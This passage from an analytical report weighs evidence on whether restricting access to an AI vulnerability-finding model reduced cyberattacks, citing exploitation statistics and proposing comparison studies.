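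The 1.4% figure comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which compares published vulnerabilities with VulnCheck's list of those used in real attacks. Published vulnerabilities rose by 45% over the previous six months, but newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. About 200 were exploited within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, which is about the normal rate.

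The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that attackers were getting faster. Part of this drop may be a side effect of the sharp rise in new vulnerabilities, which lowers the average age of exploited flaws. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks in the same period added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous ones.

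These numbers are consistent with restriction having worked, but they would look much the same if the danger had been exaggerated. Garrity leans towards the second explanation, and describes the effect of AI on vulnerabilities so far as "real but modest". It is too early to be confident of either, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

Finding flaws has also done at least a little harm. By November VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Attackers may well have learned of it from the public advisory and targeted sites that had not updated.

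To find out whether restricted access prevented attacks, researchers would need a comparison group. They could compare software scanned with Mythos to similar software that was not, and track how often attackers broke into each over a year or more. They could also compare the programme's partners to defenders given the same money and support but a public model, which would separate the effect of the restricted model from that of the extra resources. Nobody seems to have made either comparison. Anthropic chose its partners for their importance, so organisations outside the programme differ from them in many ways besides access to Mythos.

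The June expansion offers a partial substitute. About 150 organisations joined eight weeks after the first 50, so for those weeks they were important defenders without access. If Anthropic published how many severe flaws each group fixed and how many serious intrusions it suffered each month, researchers could check whether the early group did better. The result would be suggestive at best, because eight weeks is short and the early group contained more large software companies.

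Comparing restricted access with a general release is harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The closest real example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released generally in the same season. Epoch notes that no cyber catastrophe followed. That is mild evidence that a strong model can be released generally and safely, but GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse many of the requests that Glasswing's partners were free to make.
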